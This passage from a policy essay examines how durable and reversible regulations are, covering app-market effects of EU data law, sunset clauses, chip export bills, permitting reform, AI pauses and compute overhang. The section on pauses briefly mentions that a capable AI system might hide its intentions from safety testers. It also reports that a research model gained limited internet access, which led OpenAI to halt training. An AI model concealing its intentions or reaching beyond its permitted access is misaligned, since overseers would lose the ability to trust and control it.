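A response published by the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support recent versions of its operating system, then carried out the first large purge in the store's ten-year history. The number of apps fell by more than 116,000 in one day in March 2018, nearly two months before enforcement of the law began. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect. Europe also provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue,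 so it would be surprising if a European law removed a third of its apps.

These objections greatly weaken the finding on withdrawn apps but have less effect on the one on new apps. In data that Janßen and colleagues obtained for Apple's store, new releases also fell by about half, which Google's purge cannot explain. However, a maturing app market could have had fewer new releases on both platforms without any law. Some lasting loss of new apps is likely, but the true figure may be well below 47%.

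If the EU repealed the law, this effect would probably fade faster than in the example of the four companies. The average app in the data was less than two years old, so newer apps would soon have replaced most of the missing ones anyway. Once developers released new apps at the old rate, the market might look normal within a few years. The gap left by a chip factory or large cloud business that was never built lasts much longer, because a newcomer needs years and billions of dollars to fill it.

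### When large companies want a rule to stay

Large companies are likely to defend rules that drive out small competitors if the profit from the sales they gain exceeds the cost of compliance. In the example of the four companies, the largest gains $4.4 million in yearly sales when the smallest closes. At a 25% profit margin, those sales add $1.1 million a year in profit, slightly more than compliance costs, so the company benefits from the rule. At 20%, they add about $0.9 million, and the company would be better off without the rule.

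Even a company that benefited from a rule may have no reason to defend it later. Once the smallest competitor has closed, repeal would save the largest company $1 million a year. The company would lose only about $0.2 million in profit if a new competitor won 2% of the market, and nothing if nobody entered. The longer the rule's effect on competition would last after repeal, the less the largest company needs the rule. Incumbents are therefore likely to defend a rule mainly when its cost is all that keeps new competitors out.

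Large AI companies have often opposed rules, and the details of those rules help explain why. Chip controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales and gave customers to Huawei, so they did not protect Nvidia from competition. California's law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers. Elon Musk's xAI challenged Colorado's first AI law in court. That law's duties also applied to much smaller companies, but xAI seems to have expected no advantage from this. The trade group CCIA, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, opposed Connecticut's AI law.

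Support for a federal override is harder to interpret. For developers, the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have amounted to repeal, whereas an override like the FRONTIER Act could replace many state laws with one federal standard. A large company might support such a standard because it saves the cost of meeting different requirements, while the remaining duties still burden small competitors more. The company could therefore lobby for an override and still want to keep some regulation.

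The power companies that defended the mercury standard wanted to recover their costs from customers, a motive that has little to do with keeping competitors out. That motive would not apply to AI developers, because no regulator sets their prices. Developers may still want competitors to bear the same compliance costs, particularly if they adopted a practice before the law required it.

### One company's policy as an industry standard

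A dominant company can impose a standard on a whole market without a law. Google's purge of the Play Store is an example, since app developers had few other ways to reach Android users. According to the Oxford response, Google also removed apps that used certain sensitive data without publishing a privacy policy. If the EU repealed its data protection law, many developers would still need a privacy policy for as long as Google required one.

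Nvidia has similar power over the companies that rent out its chips. When it made its location checks compulsory for specialised cloud companies abroad, those that disliked the condition could not easily buy equivalent chips elsewhere. In a market with many chip suppliers, a seller that insisted on tracking might lose business to one that did not. Moran reports that shares in IREN and Nebius, two of the companies the checks could affect, rose by about 9% after the announcement, which suggests investors did not see the requirement as a burden.

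The dominant company's weaknesses also affect the whole industry. Nvidia's top lawyer testified to two House committees on 2 December. Afterwards Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of one of them, said Nvidia had probably had the controls of a company that makes video game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). If Mast is right, exports of the most important AI chips depended for years on a compliance system designed for a less sensitive product.

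Two pressures may keep Nvidia's new policy in place for now. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that the company's board formed a committee on national security and export controls during Huang's brief absence, and that S&P Global Ratings warned it could downgrade Nvidia's credit rating, partly because of the allegations of chip diversion. But if Nvidia ended compulsory tracking once Congress lost interest, no other chip supplier would be large enough to sustain it across the industry. Under the Chip Security Act, Nvidia could no longer make that decision itself.

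## Rules designed to be easy or hard to undo

Congress can take decisions away from companies, as the Chip Security Act would do with Nvidia's chip tracking. It can also take decisions away from later officials, as it did for energy permits in December 2026 and was close to doing for chip exports. Legislators can instead write rules that end or adjust without another vote.

### Rules that end or adjust by themselves

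A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. The June 2026 draft of the House AI package would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models for three years unless Congress extended the period, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Keeping the override after three years would take a majority, so opponents could end it without one.

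Congress has let some laws with sunset clauses expire and renewed others. Its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic rifles ended after ten years because there weren't enough votes to renew it. Sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. Investigators were using those powers and lobbied to keep them, while supporters of the rifle ban faced a well-organised gun lobby. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a rule's renewal depends more on whether it has influential supporters than on whether it works. If so, a sunset clause would be much more dangerous for an AI safety rule, whose benefits are spread thinly, than for an override that saves large developers money.

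A sunset also changes what companies build. The compliance system in the earlier model cost $2 million to build and $0.6 million a year to run. Ignoring interest, that comes to about $1.27 million a year if the rule lasts three years and $0.8 million if it lasts ten. A consultant who does the same work for $1 million a year is therefore cheaper only under the three-year rule. When that rule ends, the company cancels the contract and keeps little compliance infrastructure.

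A review date is weaker than an expiry date because officials must re-examine the rule, but it stays in force unless they change it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses need changing.

A rule that contains a fixed number can become stricter or looser without being amended. Training a model with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost $25 million in 2028, and a duty meant for a few rich companies will reach smaller ones. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, guarded against this, as O'Keefe and Frazier explain in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It would have applied only to models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train,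 adjusted for inflation. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar figure. This power could also have made the rule ineffective without a repeal, because the agency could have raised the number far enough to exempt every developer.

### Duties that wait until compliance is cheap

In a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier propose a different kind of start date. Under an "automatability trigger", a rule takes effect only once AI tools can do enough of the compliance work to bring its cost below a level legislators chose in advance. They place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over how much to regulate AI. Their proposal offers something to both sides, since the rule is already law but nobody has to comply while compliance is expensive.

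O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to run safety tests on other models, watch for security incidents, file transparency reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. Guarding a data centre would still take people. O'Keefe and Frazier are less optimistic than the law professor Paul Ohm, who predicts that automation will push compliance costs close to zero.

Lower building costs also make a rule easier to withdraw and bring back. In the keep-or-scrap model, the band in which the outcome depends on history is proportional to the cost of building, so cutting that cost by 90% narrows the band by 90%. The table keeps the discount rate at 8% and the yearly chance of the rule's return at 20%, and spreads the benefit across companies as before.

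| Cost to build | Cost to run each year | Companies with a system if the rule had never existed | Companies with a system after repeal | Companies for which history decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | $0.6m | 24% | 80% | 56% |
| $0.2m | $0.6m | 38% | 44% | 6% |
| $0.2m | $0.06m | 92% | 98% | 6% |

In the second row, most companies drop their systems after repeal, but bringing the rule back costs each of them only $0.2 million. In the third row, running costs have fallen too, and nearly every company would have a system even without a rule. This last result depends on customers still rewarding companies for having one, and they might care less about a safety report once anyone could produce one for almost nothing.

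Somebody has to decide when AI has met the trigger's condition, and a developer that dislikes the rule has a reason to report that its tools are not ready. A trigger tied to a market price, such as what an automated audit costs, would be harder to manipulate. Legislators also have to accept whatever harm occurs while they wait. Cheap compliance for companies doesn't help an agency whose staff still read every report by hand, so O'Keefe and Frazier recommend automating the regulator's work too.

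### The AI Overwatch Act

The Bureau of Industry and Security can loosen chip controls overnight, but the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would slow it down. The Senate version, which Senator Jim Banks and five colleagues introduced in April, would require the bureau to send each proposed licence for an advanced chip to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. The bureau would have to name the buyer and the quantity, and certify that the sale would not harm American security or supply. Officials could still refuse a licence without telling Congress, so the review would slow only loosening.

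The April bill would also have terminated every licence already granted for such chips. It would have barred sales of chips with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, the ceiling in the H200 rule. For data-centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limit would have been 4,800. The bureau could therefore have licensed an H200, at about 16,000, but not a new chip with a third of its performance.

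One of the bill's temporary measures would have required the bureau to refuse every licence until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress a national AI strategy. The bureau could not have changed the bill's thresholds until 24 months after that. The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so the department could have prolonged the ban by delaying the document, or finished it in a month if it favoured the sales. The department would also have had to judge whether China would put less effort into making its own chips if it could buy American ones, and much of the case for or against loosening the controls depends on that.

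The version that entered the Senate's defence bill in July instead extended the ban on the most advanced chips for a fixed 18 months and let the bureau license less advanced ones after certifying the sales to Congress, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

The House version would give Congress 30 days to block a sale by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act, notes that Congress has reviewed arms sales by the same process since 1976. A president can veto a joint resolution, so blocking a sale against the president's wishes takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which Congress has never achieved for an arms sale. In 2019 it passed three resolutions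 against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed all three. This record suggests that Congress would stop few sales under the act. Review may still have an effect earlier, because officials sometimes delay or change a sale that they expect the committees to oppose.

The final terms were still unclear in early December 2026. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the updated text would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, while Eastland reported three days later that the ban would last at least 18 months. Congress had not passed the defence bill that was to include the act, and congressional leaders had not released the bill's text. The White House had not endorsed the act but had added provisions on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. If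 the effort fails, stricter controls are likely to return next year under a Democratic Congress, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*.

### Permits that agencies cannot take back

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026, protects permit holders from changes in government policy. Its limits on revoking permits respond to the treatment of offshore wind farms. In December 2025 the administration, citing national security, suspended work on five of them off the East Coast, and developers lost weeks of construction before courts let them resume, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast* (2026).

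The US permitting reform law covers federal permits in effect on or after 6 November 2026, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *Trump Signs Permitting Reform Law Introducing New Protections for US Offshore Wind* (2026). Agencies may not revoke, suspend or substantially change a private project's permits unless a court order or another law requires it, the holder committed fraud or broke the permit's conditions, or new information reveals an urgent and specific danger. If an agency does so without one of these grounds, a court can reinstate the permit and make the government pay the costs of the delay. If the agency acted in bad faith, the developer can also recover up to half of what it has spent on construction, according to National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*.

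The law also limits courts. If a judge finds a flaw in a project's environmental review, the agency has up to 180 days to correct it, and the permit normally stays in force in the meantime.

Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) called these provisions the most controversial in the bill. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo on the October draft, Bookbinder (2026) objected that officials could never make a permit more protective, whatever changed, and that later administrations would have to live with Trump's energy policy. The Senate amended the draft before passing it but kept the basic prohibition.

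It is too early to tell whether the law will hold. Under Trump, agencies kept delaying approvals for wind and solar projects even after federal judges told them to stop, as Plumer and Halper report in *Trump to Sign Bill That Could Curb His Attacks on Wind* (2026). The threat of damages may work better than a court order because it makes delay expensive. But the law is an ordinary statute, so a later Congress can repeal it.

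The National Law Review lists data centres among the projects it will affect. A data centre with federal permits may therefore be harder to stop than a shipment of chips, since the April version of the Overwatch Act would have cancelled existing export licences in a single sentence.

### Whether a pause on AI would end

Limits on AI development raise the same question, because supporters usually present them as temporary. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause might never end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date, delaying its spread by more than ten years. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law. They could extend a short pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when a three-month halt at its older reactors became part of a plan to close all its reactors. Or they could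 regulate AI so strictly that the rules amount to a ban. Barnett's example is nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990.

He expects the pause to be extended because of the condition for ending it. If developers must first prove that a system is safe, and a capable system might hide its intentions from testers, no evidence may ever be enough. Other groups, such as workers who fear for their jobs, would also have reasons to defend the pause.

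Both nuclear examples are weaker than they look. Germany had legislated in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had postponed the closures only months before the accident, so the halt returned it to an older policy. Safety rules did raise costs in the United States. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that special quality requirements account for 23% of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41% of the cost of steel. But utilities had begun cancelling reactors in the 1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed.

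Critics reply that most such regimes lapse, and that a regime can help even if it doesn't last. A two-year pause that then fell apart, for example, would still have given safety researchers two years. Barnett himself lists some moratoriums that scientists or governments soon lifted, including the 1974 pause on combining DNA from different organisms, and others that hardened, such as the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to the 1963 treaty. But the nuclear moratorium had collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, so it supports the critics as much as Barnett.

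Barnett's argument is also in tension with his view that keeping a pause going for decades would probably take a world government, because any country that broke away could become immensely rich. If that is right, a pause without such a government would end by itself. He answers that the attempt could do lasting damage, and points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification. It is still disputed whether a partial, leaky ban could last ten years or more. Since 2025 governments have more often cut AI rules short than extended them, but none has yet tried to pause development.

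OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. The company had a specific fault to fix, bore the cost of the idle days and could decide when to restart. A government pause might have none of these features, so the episode is weak evidence of how long one would last. It does suggest that a pause can end quickly when the condition for ending it is narrow. Some effects outlasted the pause, as OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access.

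### What might happen when a cap is lifted

A compute overhang is the gap that builds up between the computing power developers could use and the amount a rule allows. Barnett worries that developers could close the gap almost overnight if a limit were lifted, and that governments would foresee this jump and refuse to lift the limit.

The size of the jump depends on what the rule restricts. Barnett says computing prices halve every two to three years, and cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given image-recognition result every nine months. Suppose governments ban large training runs for three years, prices halve every two and a half years, and methods keep improving at that rate. When the ban ended, a developer with an unchanged budget could buy 2.3 times as much compute and get 16 times as much from each unit, a 37-fold jump. If governments instead capped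 the operations in each run, developers could adopt better methods as they appeared, and only the 2.3-fold gain from lower prices would build up. If budgets would have doubled every year without the cap, the build-up under the cap would be about 18-fold.

Regulators could make a sudden jump less likely by raising the cap in steps, provided they kept to the schedule. In the 18-fold case, a cap raised fivefold each year would stop binding after about four and a half years. A sudden jump is also less likely because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, although they would still buy many to run models for customers and could turn some of those to training later. Very large runs also take engineering experience that developers would not gain under a cap. China's import restrictions offer a small example of a build-up. Beijing could release the H200s waiting in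 Hong Kong all at once or a few at a time.

### Keeping options open, and being believed

The classic argument for reversible choices comes from two 1974 papers, one by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop natural land when the value of preserving it is uncertain. If development is permanent and better information will arrive later, leaving the land undeveloped is worth more than its average benefit suggests, even to someone who does not mind risk, because that choice can still be changed.

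Suppose a government can approve the sale of a technology that it could never get back. There is a 60% chance that the buyer will use the technology harmlessly, in which case the sale would bring $100 million, and a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the sale would cost $120 million. Selling now is worth $12 million on average. If the government will know the buyer's intentions in a year, and waiting cuts the gain to $90 million, waiting is worth $54 million on average, because the government will sell only if the buyer is harmless.

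The argument for reversibility favours whichever choice can be undone, but people disagree about which one that is. Supporters of chip controls stress that exported chips do not come back. Opponents stress that a control can create a permanent rival, as Japan's controls on hydrogen fluoride did in South Korea. Waiting can also have permanent effects if a company that would have started during the delay never does.

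Companies and rivals also respond to how long they expect a rule to last. Coal generators installed mercury controls more slowly while they doubted that the federal standard would survive. A sunset clause invites the same doubt, so it can make a rule less effective while it lasts. Under trade controls, a foreign buyer who expects a ban to end soon has less reason to build a substitute, but one who expects supply to stop again has more. Washington's frequent changes to its chip rules led Chinese buyers to expect more cutoffs. To change that expectation, the United States would have to guarantee supply about as firmly as the new permitting law protects a wind farm, and would then lose the power to cut China off. Congress is moving away from such a guarantee.

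A rule can make some parts hard to change and others easy. Legislators can fix a duty and its purpose while letting a threshold change on a published schedule. Companies can plan around a schedule more easily than a sudden revision.

Supporters of regulation add that deregulation is also hard to reverse, so a government that removes a rule to keep its options open may lose some of them. Audit firms close, specialists take other jobs, and companies that grew without the rule lobby against its return. Legislators may also exempt whatever people built in the meantime, as the EU does for high-risk AI systems sold before its requirements take effect. The new permitting law goes further by preventing a later administration from applying stricter standards to projects that already have permits.

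The evidence is mixed, however. Helmet use recovered when Louisiana restored its law, and the United States tightened its chip rules within a year of opening sales of the H200. Restoring a rule works best when people can easily return to their old conduct and nothing irreversible happened while it was gone. The second condition fails when developers publish an AI model's weights for download, because a new law can bind the developer but cannot recall copies people already have.
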